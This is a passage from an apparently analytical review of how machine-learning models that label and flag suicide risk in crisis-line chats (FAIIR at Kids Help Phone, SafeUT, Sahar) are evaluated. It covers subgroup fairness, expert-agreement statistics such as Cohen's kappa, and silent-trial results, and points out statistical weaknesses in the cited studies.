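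The medium group matters more to a service than one would think from the averages. A counsellor who picks up a conversation with a high flag already expects to ask about suicide. A second warning is most useful when someone starts with an ordinary problem and mentions suicide later, but FAIIR is more likely to give no warning in these conversations.

### The claim that FAIIR treats groups equally

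Obadinma and colleagues compared FAIIR's results by gender, sexual orientation, identity (such as being a refugee or disabled) and ethnicity. F1 was between 0.59 and 0.69 in every subgroup. This rules out a drastic failure in the larger subgroups, but it does not support their conclusion that FAIIR performed equitably across all demographic groups.

The first difficulty with the subgroup comparisons is that they include only people who completed the survey, which 17% of service users do. The gender comparison covers 7,932 conversations, or 5.6% of the test set, and the ethnicity comparison covers about 2%. Respondents also seem to differ from other service users. Average recall was 0.81 for the whole test set but 0.85 to 0.87 in all the large subgroups, so FAIIR had higher recall on conversations with people who answered the survey than with those who did not. That gap is wider than most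 of the gaps between subgroups. People who stopped replying, or whose conversation ended with an ambulance on the way, are probably less likely to fill in a survey afterwards.

Some subgroups were also very small: 10 conversations were with First Nations service users, 17 with deaf service users and 32 with trans women. Recall for the First Nations group was 0.73, well below the average. But in a group of 10, one conversation in which FAIIR missed every label instead of finding them all would lower average recall by 0.10. The test therefore cannot show whether the low recall reflects a serious problem or chance results in one or two conversations. The 134 conversations with service users of African or Caribbean ancestry give slightly firmer grounds for concern. Precision was 0.51 for this group, compared with 0.57 for people of European ancestry, so a somewhat larger share of their suggested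 labels was wrong.

The significance test does not establish that performance is equal across subgroups. Obadinma and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 and interpret it as showing no significant difference between the subgroups and the overall result, but a p-value that low normally indicates a significant difference. The reported value may be an error, since the subgroups' F1 scores average about 0.64, the same as the overall figure. Even a high p-value would not have shown that the groups were equal, because tests on small samples often miss real differences. To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and then show that the true gap is very likely smaller.

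Even with a larger sample, the comparison could hide differences between groups. It averages over all 19 labels, so FAIIR could miss suicide more often in one group and make up for it by detecting anxiety better. It also treats the counsellors' labels as correct for everyone, so if counsellors tended to overlook abuse when talking to people from a particular community, FAIIR would score well for overlooking it too.

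### Tests of risk labels at other services

FAIIR's results can't show how well a model finds the people in greatest danger, because Kids Help Phone's suicide label is too broad. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, which used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text app in Utah and neighbouring states. SafeUT's counsellors, who are licensed social workers or qualified to become licensed, rate each conversation as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or an emergency referral. The researchers merged the last three into "higher risk", which applied to 14.7% of conversations.

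At Sahar, the Israeli chat service, Grimland and colleagues tested whether SR-BERT could recognise chats with suicidal thoughts. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues then tried a harder task in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (2025). They left out everyone without suicidal thoughts and tried to separate 312 chats with imminent risk from 2,997 with general suicide risk.

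| Model and task | Share with the label | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIIR: suicide mentioned or not | about 17% in later conversations | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| SR-BERT, Sahar: suicidal thoughts or not | 17.5% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SafeUT: higher or lower risk | 14.7% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Sahar: imminent or general suicide risk | 9.4% | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Results are worse for judging danger than for detecting the topic of suicide. The studies differ in language, data and design, so their results cannot be compared exactly, but part of this gap is to be expected. Most conversations without a suicide label are about something else, such as exams or a break-up, and a model can rank them low without being able to judge risk. These easy cases raise the AUC. The study of imminent risk excluded them, so its model had to distinguish people at imminent risk from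 others who were also talking about suicide.

The model for imminent risk was also much simpler than the others. It counted expressions from a lexicon like SR-BERT's and combined the counts with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each count. Grimland and colleagues tried a lexicon-based model on the easier task, and its AUC of 0.77 is a fairer comparison. A large language model might score higher than 0.69 on imminent risk, but this study does not show how much higher. At the reported rates, the imminent-risk model would find about 154 of the 312 imminent chats, miss 158, and wrongly flag about 175 others. Levi-Belz and colleagues call this performance moderate and advise caution. Services should not take the absence of a flag as reassurance, because the model would miss about half of the people in the most danger.

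Levi-Belz and colleagues' label also records a decision, which makes the findings partly circular. A chat counted as imminent risk when the volunteer and an on-call supervisor agreed to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. Stating a plan with intent was the strongest predictor, but such a statement usually leads the volunteer to consult the supervisor. The researchers acknowledge that Sahar's procedures may have inflated this result. They find it more informative that suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted imminent risk, because those thoughts do not routinely trigger an emergency response. Expressions of depression and emotional pain were associated with lower odds of an imminent label. This is not evidence that depression makes anyone safer, because people in immediate danger may have spent less of the chat describing long-term suffering than other suicidal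 people did.

The two services' researchers also disagree about whether models should use expert lexicons. Broadbent and colleagues argue that these lexicons are bound to be incomplete and that models trained only on conversations should adapt better to new languages and settings. Grimland and colleagues' lexicon did raise recall at Sahar, but neither group tested its model on another service's conversations, so whether one approach adapts better is still unknown.

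### SafeUT's errors, read one by one

Broadbent and colleagues compared their neural network with a much simpler model that weighs individual words and pairs of words. The AUCs were close, at 0.90 for the network and 0.88 for the simple model, but recall was 62% for the network and only 40% for the simple model, which the researchers treat as a major advantage. Some of this difference may come from the threshold, because the simple model flagged fewer conversations and had a higher precision, at 76% against 60%. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the higher-risk conversations. Here too, the model that missed more people was slightly more accurate. The published rates imply an accuracy of about 89% for the simple model and 88% for the network, while labelling every conversation lower risk would score 85%.

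The network's recall has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, because the test set was a tenth of the data and had around 88 higher-risk conversations. The paper's much smaller figure, 0.54 points, measures only how much the result varied when the researchers retrained the network and tested it on the same conversations.

The most useful part of the study is its review of the errors. Four reviewers read the 32 conversations that the network had rated lower risk and the counsellor higher, and the 33 where the ratings were reversed. They agreed with the counsellor on 17 of the 32 and with the network on the other 15. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour came up in 24 of the 32. In 20, the service user's distress or danger had largely eased by the end, which Broadbent and colleagues take as a sign that the network's lower rating may sometimes have been appropriate.

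That interpretation suits a summary of how the conversation ended, but not a warning system. Someone who was in danger for half an hour and then calmed down, perhaps because the counsellor handled it well, still needed attention during that half hour. SafeUT also asks counsellors to rate the conversation as a whole, so a high rating can be correct even if the conversation ended well.

Among the 33 false alarms, 20 included suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 11 included abuse, and 12 involved referral to emergency responders, a hospital or a mobile crisis team. The 12 referrals are surprising because an emergency referral should have put a conversation in the higher-risk group. Some may have been for reasons other than suicide, or discussed but never carried out. In other cases the original label may well be wrong, which would mean the network's correct answer was counted as an error.

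The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the reviewers agreed with the network on these 33 conversations. According to its table, they judged 13 to be higher risk, but according to its text, they judged only 40% to be lower risk, which would make about 20 higher risk. Using the table's figure, the reviewers agreed with the counsellor in 37 of the 65 disputed conversations, whereas using the text's figure, they agreed with the network in about 35. The claim that the network was right where the counsellors were mistaken is therefore weaker than it first appears.

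Rereading only the disagreements also favours the model. A reviewer can reclassify an apparent error as correct, but nobody checks the conversations in which the counsellor and the model made the same mistake. If both overlooked a person at risk, the conversation still counts as a success. A fair check would also include a random sample of the agreements.

### What the original label leaves out

The scores for FAIIR, SR-BERT and the SafeUT network all use a counsellor's or volunteer's label as the reference. Every suicide label that FAIIR can find or miss is therefore one that a counsellor had already recognised. A test on archived conversations with their original labels cannot measure whether a model catches what a busy person missed, which is the benefit services most want.

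Counsellors also sometimes know things that are not in the transcript. Broadbent and colleagues note that SafeUT's counsellors may be able to see a person's earlier contacts. A higher-risk label could be based on something the person said last month, which a model given only today's conversation would have no way to predict.

Repeat contacts could also make a test too easy. FAIIR's archive has about two conversations per service user, and the researchers could not link conversations from the same person, so some people must appear in both the training and the test data. A model might do better on someone's second conversation because it trained on the first, which could involve the same family conflict or similar phrasing. This would make the results too optimistic for first-time users, though perhaps only slightly.

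Researchers also decide which conversations to include. Shout's team left out 85,803 very short or very long conversations, almost a third of the total. This makes sense for studying how an ordinary conversation unfolds, but good average results may not apply to the long, high-risk conversations where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Clues from the counsellor and from the ending

Most of these tests gave the model the whole conversation, including the counsellor's messages. When counsellors think someone is in danger, they tend to ask direct questions about suicide, try to find out where the person is, and explain that a supervisor is joining or that help is coming. A model can learn to connect those messages with a suicide or higher-risk label. It would then score well on finished transcripts partly by detecting that the counsellor was already worried.

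Relying on counsellors' messages does no harm if the model only helps to fill in a form afterwards, but it matters a great deal for the queue, where no counsellor has asked anything yet. Broadbent and colleagues reasonably regard the inclusion of these messages as a strength, because the meaning of an answer such as "yes" depends on the question. But a model that relies on them would be least helpful when a counsellor forgets to ask about suicide, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

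Broadbent and colleagues provide some evidence about earlier stages of a conversation. They chose three SafeUT conversations at random from different types of result and plotted the network's risk score after each message. The score rose sharply after an explicit statement about suicide and when a distressed person stopped replying. It fell during casual conversation near the end. These curves look sensible, but three examples are too few to show how often a warning would come in time.

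The Sahar researchers looked at many more chats. Grimland and colleagues found that hopelessness was strongly associated with suicide risk a fifth of the way through the chat, with an odds ratio of 2.73. An odds ratio above 1 means the label is more likely when the factor is present. Levi-Belz and colleagues found that statements of a plan and intent predicted imminent risk after a quarter of the chat, with an odds ratio of 1.56. Warning signs can evidently appear early, but an odds ratio for one factor does not show how many people at risk a model would find at that point, or how many false alarms it would raise. A live system also could not use these time points directly, because nobody knows when a chat is a quarter finished until it has ended.

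Researchers could measure the problem by scoring the same model on three versions of each archived conversation: the opening message alone, everything before the counsellor's first question about suicide, and the full transcript with the counsellor's messages removed. If recall for the suicide label fell from 0.87 to 0.50 on the opening message, a service would know not to use that model to order its queue. Obadinma and colleagues report no such comparison for FAIIR.

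## Agreement with expert labellers

When a model's label differs from the counsellor's original one, the archived records cannot show which is correct. Researchers therefore ask experts to review some of the conversations, and compare the experts' judgements with the model's labels. In a blind review, the experts label each conversation without seeing the model's suggestions. In an open review, they see the suggestions and say whether they agree. The results depend heavily on the kind of review and how the researchers calculated agreement.

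### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two labellers give the same answer. Suppose a model and an expert each decide whether one label applies to 1,000 conversations:

| | Expert applies the label | Expert does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applies the label | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model does not | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

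raw agreement = (20 + 920) ÷ 1,000 = 94%

Nearly all of this agreement comes from conversations where neither applied the label. They agreed on only 20 of the 80 conversations where at least one did.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. In the example, each applies the label to 5% of conversations. If they did so at random, both would apply it to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of conversations and both would leave it off 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance.

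kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. These names are only conventions and don't reflect the consequences of a disagreement.

Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If the model and the expert had each applied the label to half of the 1,000 conversations and still disagreed on 60, raw agreement would again be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88. Comparing kappas from samples with different mixes of conversations is therefore risky.

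Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. Each conversation's score is the share of labeller pairs who agree. If two of three experts apply the suicide label and one does not, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the conversation scores one third. The average score over all conversations replaces raw agreement in the formula, and chance agreement comes from how often the whole group used each label.

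Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It still works if some experts labelled only part of the sample, and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. This makes it a good choice for risk labels, because a split between low and imminent risk is much more serious than one between high and imminent risk.

Raw agreement can also make a model look much better than kappa does in real data. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* compares a model's suicide-risk flags with moderators' decisions to start a risk protocol, and reports 90.26% agreement, in line with what it calls industry standards. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.55. Moderators started the protocol in only 14,401 of 169,802 cases, so a model that never flagged anyone would have agreed with them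 91.5% of the time. Even 0.55 may be too high, because the flags are meant to help moderators, who probably saw many of them before deciding.

### When a conversation has several labels

These formulas assume one decision per conversation, but Kids Help Phone's list requires 19, one for each label. Suppose an expert chooses grief and isolation, and the model suggests grief, anxiety and depression. They agree that grief applies and that 15 other labels do not, so their raw agreement is 16 out of 19, or 84%. Yet they share only one of the four labels that either of them chose, and a test that required identical sets would give the conversation a score of zero.

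Researchers can avoid this by calculating a separate kappa for each label, but they need a large sample. If a label appears in only two of 40 conversations, a single changed decision can shift its kappa sharply. Agreement also depends on how many labels each person chooses. A counsellor finishing a shift may record only the main issue, while an expert in a study has time to list everything, so their labels may differ even if they understood the conversation in the same way.

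Some researchers give partial credit for near misses. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, tested models that assign one of 37 emotions to each message in Crisis Text Line conversations about grief. They preferred a similarity score to exact matching because confusing "hopeless" with "worthlessness" is a smaller mistake than confusing it with "joy". That is reasonable, but their chosen model's similarity scores of 0.97 to 0.98 make it hard to distinguish good labelling from bad. The paper describes a message about loneliness that the model labelled "hopeful". Badawi and colleagues also used similarity to match Llama 3's labels to the experts', so their scores may give credit for some near misses.

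### The FAIIR expert study

Obadinma and colleagues asked 12 trained counsellors to review 40 conversations from Kids Help Phone's archive as experts. Six counsellors reviewed each conversation, three in an open review and three in a blind one, which produced 240 annotations. The open reviewers could accept or reject FAIIR's labels and add missing ones. The blind reviewers chose their own labels and divided them into primary labels, for the most pressing concerns, and secondary ones.

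The preprint's main result is 90.9% agreement between the reviewers and FAIIR. FAIIR suggested 165 labels across the 40 conversations and, by majority vote, missed 13. Reviewers mostly agreed with its suggestions for anxiety or stress, bullying, relationships, suicide, emotional abuse and people seeking help for someone else. They disagreed more often about grief, self-harm, physical abuse, eating and body image, and "other". A service would particularly want to get the self-harm and physical abuse labels right.

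The researchers also compared FAIIR's labels and the original labels with the experts' labels. Three reviewers rarely choose identical sets, so the researchers used five rules for deciding which labels counted as the experts' answer:

| Labels that count as the experts' answer | FAIIR: precision | FAIIR: recall | FAIIR: F1 | Original labels: precision | Original labels: recall | Original labels: F1 |
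|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary for all three reviewers | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Primary for a majority | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Primary for at least one | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Primary or secondary for a majority | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Primary or secondary for at least one | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
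| Average of the five rules | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

FAIIR's F1 ranges from 0.48 to 0.73 because the rule for choosing reference labels differs between rows, while its suggestions stay the same. A strict rule leaves few reference labels, so FAIIR finds nearly all of them but many of its suggestions count as wrong. With a loose rule, fewer suggestions count as wrong but FAIIR misses more of the reference labels. The average F1 of 0.64 does not correspond to any standard that a service would use.

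FAIIR matched the experts better than the original labels did under all five rules, in both precision and recall. Suggesting more labels would normally have lowered its precision, so that alone does not explain the better match.

### What the 90.9% measures

The preprint is inconsistent about which review produced which result. Its text and a caption attribute the 90.9% to the blind review, but the same caption describes reviewers agreeing or disagreeing with FAIIR's labels and pointing out missing ones, which was the open reviewers' task. Another caption attributes the five-rule comparison to the open review, although only the blind reviewers divided their labels into primary and secondary. Most likely, the 90.9% comes from the open review and the table above comes from the blind one.

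The numbers support this. If the 90.9% had come from the blind reviewers, about nine in ten of FAIIR's suggestions should match the labels that most of those reviewers chose. In the table, 67% do, and the share rises to only 88% when a match requires just one reviewer to have mentioned the label.

The calculation behind the 90.9% is also unclear. Obadinma and colleagues describe it as an average across conversations, ranging from 33% to 100%. Agreement over all 19 labels would rarely fall to 33%, because FAIIR would have to be wrong about 12 or 13 of them. The figure is more likely to be the share of suggested labels that reviewers accepted, since 150 out of 165 is 90.9%. If so, it is closer to precision than to overall agreement, and it does not count the 13 missed labels.

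Obadinma and colleagues do not correct the 90.9% agreement figure for chance, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate. The 40 conversations required 760 decisions. If reviewers accepted 150 suggestions, rejected 15 and added 13 labels, kappa would be about 0.89, so chance explains little of the agreement. The larger problem is that reviewers had probably seen FAIIR's answer, and people accept a plausible label more readily than they think of it unprompted. Against the blind reviewers' majority labels, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.82, kappa would be about 0.67, which would still be respectable and a better headline figure.

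*npj Digital Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2025, and its description of the two reviews is worth checking before quoting the 90.9%. At least the scores for the majority rule that counts primary and secondary labels seem unchanged from the preprint, because Badawi and colleagues cite the journal version for the same figures.

### Whether FAIIR is better than the original labels

The comparison with the original labels matters more than the 90.9% because it suggests that FAIIR could correct counsellors' records as well as reproduce them. But the 40 conversations are a poor sample for testing this.

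Obadinma and colleagues drew 20 of them at random from test conversations with at least four original labels. They call these representative, although counsellors usually record only one or two labels. They chose some of the other 20 so that all 19 labels appeared. Others were long conversations with only one or two original labels, which were likely to look incomplete to reviewers asked to list every issue. They chose the last few because the original labels seemed wrong or incomplete.

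This selection biases the comparison against the original labels. If the last few were five conversations on which the original labels scored zero, the labels' average F1 on the other 35 would be 0.47 × 40 ÷ 35 = 0.54, still below FAIIR's 0.64. Those conversations alone probably do not explain the whole gap, but together with the long conversations that had few labels, they might explain much of it. Scoring the 20 random conversations separately would help, and a new random sample of ordinary conversations would be better.

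The reviewers also had an easier task than the original counsellors, who labelled each conversation after handling it live. But the counsellors may have had more information, because anonymisation sometimes removed whole sentences and the reviewers may have read the anonymised transcripts.

The statistics provide less certainty than they appear to. The preprint gives FAIIR's average F1 as 0.64 ± 0.11, but the 0.11 is the spread across the five rules and does not show how much the result might change with another 40 conversations. Obadinma and colleagues also report that FAIIR's advantage is highly significant (p < 0.001), but their text describes a test of FAIIR against the original labels, while the caption describes a different test. The natural test would compare the two F1 scores conversation by conversation, since both sets of labels belong to the same 40 transcripts.

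After the review, the researchers changed FAIIR's thresholds and scored it again on the same 40 conversations. Average precision rose from 0.62 to 0.66, which they highlight in their discussion, but average recall fell from 0.82 to 0.76 and F1 stayed at 0.64. The gain in precision needs to be confirmed on other conversations, because the researchers used these ones to choose the thresholds.

FAIIR's suggestions may nevertheless be better than many of the original labels. Obadinma and colleagues credit its understanding of context, but a simpler explanation is that pooling thousands of people's labels can correct one person's lapse. FAIIR's scores reflect how often counsellors record a label in similar conversations. If they record grief in 70% of the conversations where it clearly applies, a model with a threshold of 0.25 will suggest it in nearly all of them, including the 30% where the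 counsellor forgot to record it.

### The 129-conversation study

In Badawi and colleagues' test of the 39-label list, three experts each ranked up to five labels per conversation across 129 conversations, producing 387 annotations. The experts were Kids Help Phone counsellors who had also worked in supervision and quality assurance. The researchers used three rules to combine the experts' choices, and an invented conversation shows how much the rule matters.

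Suppose the first expert ranks depression, suicide and isolation, in that order. The second ranks depression, relationships and suicide, and the third ranks suicide, depression and anxiety. The model suggests depression and isolation.

| Rule | Reference labels | Model's precision | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: in all three experts' top two | Depression | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Majority: in at least two experts' top two | Depression, suicide | 0.50 | 0.50 |
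| Any: chosen by at least one expert | Depression, suicide, isolation, relationships, anxiety | 1.00 | 0.40 |

All three experts chose the label "suicide", but one ranked it third, so the consensus rule drops it. A model that missed this label altogether then has perfect recall. The consensus rule can discard a label that every expert considered relevant, even though it may look like the most demanding of the three rules.

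Llama 3's real scores followed a similar pattern. Its suggestions stayed the same, but recall fell from 0.67 under the consensus rule to 0.40 under the any rule. Precision was highest under the any rule, at 0.58. Badawi and colleagues conclude that the consensus rule gave the best balance, but a service should choose the rule according to what it wants to avoid. The recall of 0.40 is the relevant figure for a service that wants to avoid missing a serious issue that one expert noticed.

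Badawi and colleagues cite an accuracy of 0.96 for the longer list, which compares Llama 3's labels with the experts'. A list's reliability depends on how consistently different people use it. The paper does not report a Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for the three experts, either of which would have measured this. It also does not compare how well experts agreed when using the old and new lists, so its claim that the longer list improved expert agreement lacks direct support.

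The sample was deliberately difficult, emphasising ambiguous conversations and those covering several topics, which may have lowered the scores. But its conversations were also short, with a median of 580 tokens and a maximum of 1,215, compared with a median of 850 in the FAIIR paper. The study therefore provides little evidence about the longest conversations.

### What experts thought of the keyphrases

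The experts also rated the keyphrases that Llama 3 wrote for each conversation. They judged 81% of the phrases accurate. In 74% of the ratings, they judged that the phrases together covered the most relevant topics.

Accuracy varied with the subject. It was 100% for conversations that experts had labelled as being about racism, 96% for ableism and 94% for suicide, but only 53% for sexism and 61% for online exploitation. These figures measure whether experts considered the phrases written for a conversation accurate, not whether any of the phrases mentioned its subject. Five accurate phrases about school and family would score 100% even if the service user had also described a plan to end their life.

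Experts rated the keyphrases as somewhat more useful than the longer label list:

| Experts agreed that the output... | 39 labels | Keyphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects young people's lived experience | 81% | 74% |
| Captures subtle details | 53% | 56% |
| Is useful for understanding the conversations | 61% | 75% |

About three-quarters also considered the keyphrases more effective than FAIIR. All of these ratings came from an open review, in which experts judged text already in front of them. In a blind comparison, experts would write their own phrases first, and researchers would then count how many of the experts' topics the model had covered.

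Experts also judged the matches in the paper's small search test. The keyphrase search outperformed the analyst in two comparisons, but the abstract reports only the larger lead, which was for bullying.

### Sahar's check of its volunteers

Levi-Belz and colleagues tested labels that bear much more directly on urgent decisions. Three clinical psychologists who specialise in suicide prevention reviewed 600 chats from Sahar, the Israeli crisis chat service. They sorted the chats into no suicide risk, general suicide risk and imminent risk without knowing the volunteers' labels. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.731.

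The sample contained 200 chats from each of the volunteers' three categories, which makes it possible to work out the raw agreement. With an even split, chance agreement is one third whichever categories the psychologists preferred:

raw agreement = 1/3 + 0.731 × 2/3 = 82%

The volunteers and psychologists therefore disagreed on about 108 of the 600 chats. Levi-Belz and colleagues call the agreement satisfactory, and it is for research, but for emergency decisions it matters which chats the two groups disagreed on. If most of the disagreements were between general and imminent risk, the labels would be least reliable where the service has to decide whether to involve the police. A single kappa cannot show whether this is the case, because it counts all disagreements equally, even those between no risk and imminent risk.

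The even split also makes the sample very different from an ordinary day's chats, most of which do not involve suicide, so the 82% and the kappa might not hold in routine work. The psychologists did not see the labels during their review, but a volunteer's messages could have revealed that the volunteer considered the danger imminent. Such clues could have inflated the measured agreement.

### How well experts agree with each other

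A model's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. If two psychologists have a kappa of 0.60 with each other, a model that reaches 0.60 with each of them is doing about as well as the test can show. Neither of the Kids Help Phone studies reports how well the experts agreed with each other. The Sahar study reports agreement between volunteers and psychologists, but not among the three psychologists. It does report a kappa of 0.811 for two suicide researchers who assigned sentences from 50 chats to categories such as self-harm, but agreeing on what a sentence expresses is probably easier than agreeing on how much danger someone is in.

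*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) compares experts' labels with one another, but for the type of crisis, not the level of risk. Four people with backgrounds in psychology, mental health work and lived experience labelled 206 texts from public datasets, choosing one of seven labels for each text: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking behaviour, or no crisis. Their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.55).

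Some of the disagreement probably comes from the rule of one label per text. If someone mentions both self-harm and suicidal thoughts, two experts can recognise both and still choose different labels. But the task was also simpler than assessing a crisis conversation, because the texts showed only one side of any exchange and every category had a definition. Experts would probably not agree much better on the level of risk in a long conversation, where they also have to weigh intent, access to means and what might happen next.

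### Whether a model can stand in for a labeller

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used their comparison to choose a model that could label a larger set of texts. Three language models labelled the same 206 texts, and the researchers calculated each model's average kappa with the four experts:

| Pair | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout and an expert | 0.581 |
| GPT-5 nano and an expert | 0.631 |
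| GPT-4o mini and an expert | 0.645 |

All three models agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o mini to label another 2,046 texts. This is a sensible method for research on that scale, and much better than assuming a model labels well because its explanations sound convincing.

GPT-4o mini's higher average kappa does not show that it is a better judge than the experts. A model that always chooses the most conventional reading will agree fairly well with every expert, while each expert has individual habits that lower agreement with the others. If four experts each noticed a different subtle warning sign that the rest missed, the model could miss all four and still have the highest average kappa. The researchers also chose the best of three models on the same texts that they used to measure agreement, which can make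 the chosen model look slightly better than it is.

The models were also very consistent. When each model labelled the texts three times, Fleiss' kappa across its three runs was between 0.86 and 0.94. Consistency is useful for record-keeping because similar conversations should get similar labels, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

A fairer test leaves out one expert at a time. With three experts, the researcher takes the labels that two of them agree on, measures how well the third expert and the model each match those labels, and repeats this with each of the other experts left out. If the model does at least as well as the left-out expert every time, there is some reason to let it replace one of the three. Obadinma and colleagues could apply this test to FAIIR, since three blind reviewers labelled each conversation.

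A crisis service would need to run the test separately for each serious label and decide beforehand how large a shortfall it could accept. It would also need many more than 40 conversations. If 15 of them involved suicide and the model correctly labelled 13, its recall would be 87%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. Passing the test would justify using the model in place of one reviewer among several to label archived conversations, but not relying on it alone to label someone's danger, because none of the experts in the test worked alone.

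### Why agreement is not correctness

Expert labels establish different things for different questions. A second reader can check whether a service user mentioned a plan by finding the passage in the text. Whether "isolation" applies depends partly on how the service defines the word, so experts may disagree if the definition is vague. Imminent risk is a prediction about what someone will do in the next hours or days, so experts can agree completely and still be wrong.

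Services can rarely check such predictions against what happened, because many service users are anonymous and the service may never learn how they are. Even when it does, the outcome is hard to interpret. If the police reach someone who then survives the night, the label may have been a false alarm, or the police may have saved the person's life.

Experts can also share blind spots. Kids Help Phone's reviewers work for the same service as the counsellors whose labels trained FAIIR. If the service's training leads people to overlook a form of abuse, the counsellors, the model and the reviewers may all leave it out, and the omission would count as agreement.

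Combining experts' labels can also hide useful disagreement. In the study by Gong and colleagues, two researchers each annotated the same 100 conversations and discussed every difference until they agreed. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but the final labels no longer show which messages were difficult. A majority vote can do more harm. If only one of three experts notices a veiled reference to suicide, the other two outvote her, and a model that also flags it is marked wrong. Researchers should therefore keep each expert's labels alongside the combined ones and read the conversations in which only some of the experts saw a danger.

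## Silent trials and live use

Tests on archived data and expert reviews only show how a model handles past conversations. In a silent trial, the model runs on new conversations while counsellors work as usual without seeing its output. These conversations may include events, slang and changes to the service that did not exist when the researchers trained the model. Counsellors also label the conversations independently of the model, which they can no longer do once they see its suggestions.

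A silent trial can't show whether suggestions help anyone, because counsellors don't see them. It can't measure how often counsellors would accept a wrong label or feel reassured by a missing one, or whether service users would get an answer sooner. As in tests on archived data, a correct suggestion also counts as an error if the counsellor forgot to record the label.

### FAIIR on new conversations

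Obadinma and colleagues ran FAIIR on 84,832 Kids Help Phone conversations from February to September 2023. These conversations involved 57,031 service users and 2,038 counsellors, some of whom probably also appear in the training data. This was FAIIR's first test on later conversations, because the archived test had used conversations from the same five years as the training data.

The preprint describes these conversations as batches collected over the period. It does not report whether FAIIR processed them as they came in, how long it took to produce labels, or whether the software ever failed. The trial is therefore good evidence of how FAIIR performs on newer conversations, but it shows little about how reliably the software would run in a working service.

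| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived, threshold 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Silent trial, threshold 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 27% |
| Silent trial, later thresholds | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 27% |

Obadinma and colleagues report that the averages dropped by less than 2% at the 0.25 threshold, although the rounded figures for recall and F1 each fell by two percentage points.

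In the preprint, the rows of individual label results for thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 appear to be swapped. Recall for the suicide label is printed as 0.74 at 0.25 and 0.87 at 0.5, but lowering a threshold cannot reduce recall, because it keeps every existing suggestion and may add more. All 19 labels show the same reversal. The results for the later thresholds also support a swap, since the later suicide threshold was 0.3 and its recall of 0.85 falls between 0.87 at 0.25 and 0.74 at 0.5. Anyone who took the printed rows at face value would conclude that FAIIR had become much worse at finding the suicide label, when its recall had not changed.

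With the rows in the right order, F1 fell for 15 of the 19 labels. The largest drops were for tests of the system (0.53 to 0.38), gender or sexual identity (0.67 to 0.57), people seeking help for someone else (0.76 to 0.67) and pranks (0.45 to 0.36). Suicide fell from 0.73 to 0.70. With all labels weighted equally, average F1 fell by about four points, twice as much as the headline average, which depends mostly on the common labels.

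Some of the lower precision probably comes from a change in the mix of conversations. Counsellors recorded physical abuse in 0.94% of the new conversations, compared with 1.19% of the archived test set, and emotional abuse in 1.9%, compared with 2.4%. FAIIR's AUC for both labels held steady, so it ranked conversations about as well as before, but when fewer conversations have a label, a larger share of the suggestions for it will be wrong. Precision fell from 0.33 to 0.30 for physical abuse and from 0.35 to 0.29 for emotional abuse. It is unclear from these figures whether young people mentioned abuse less often or counsellors recorded it less often.

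FAIIR's 90.9% agreement with counsellors comes from the expert review of 40 conversations, although the Vector Institute attributes it to the silent trial in its post.

### The suicide label in 1,000 conversations

Counsellors recorded the suicide label in 14,797 of the new conversations, or about 174 in every 1,000. At a threshold of 0.25, FAIIR's recall was 0.87 and its precision was 0.59:

- labels found: 174 × 0.87 = 151
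- labels missed: 174 − 151 = 23
- all suggestions: 151 ÷ 0.59 = 256
- suggestions that do not match the counsellor's label: 256 − 151 = 105

The same calculation for the other thresholds shows what a service would gain and lose by raising it:

| Threshold | Suggestions | Found | Missed | Not matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 256 | 151 | 23 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 239 | 148 | 26 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 179 | 129 | 45 | 50 |

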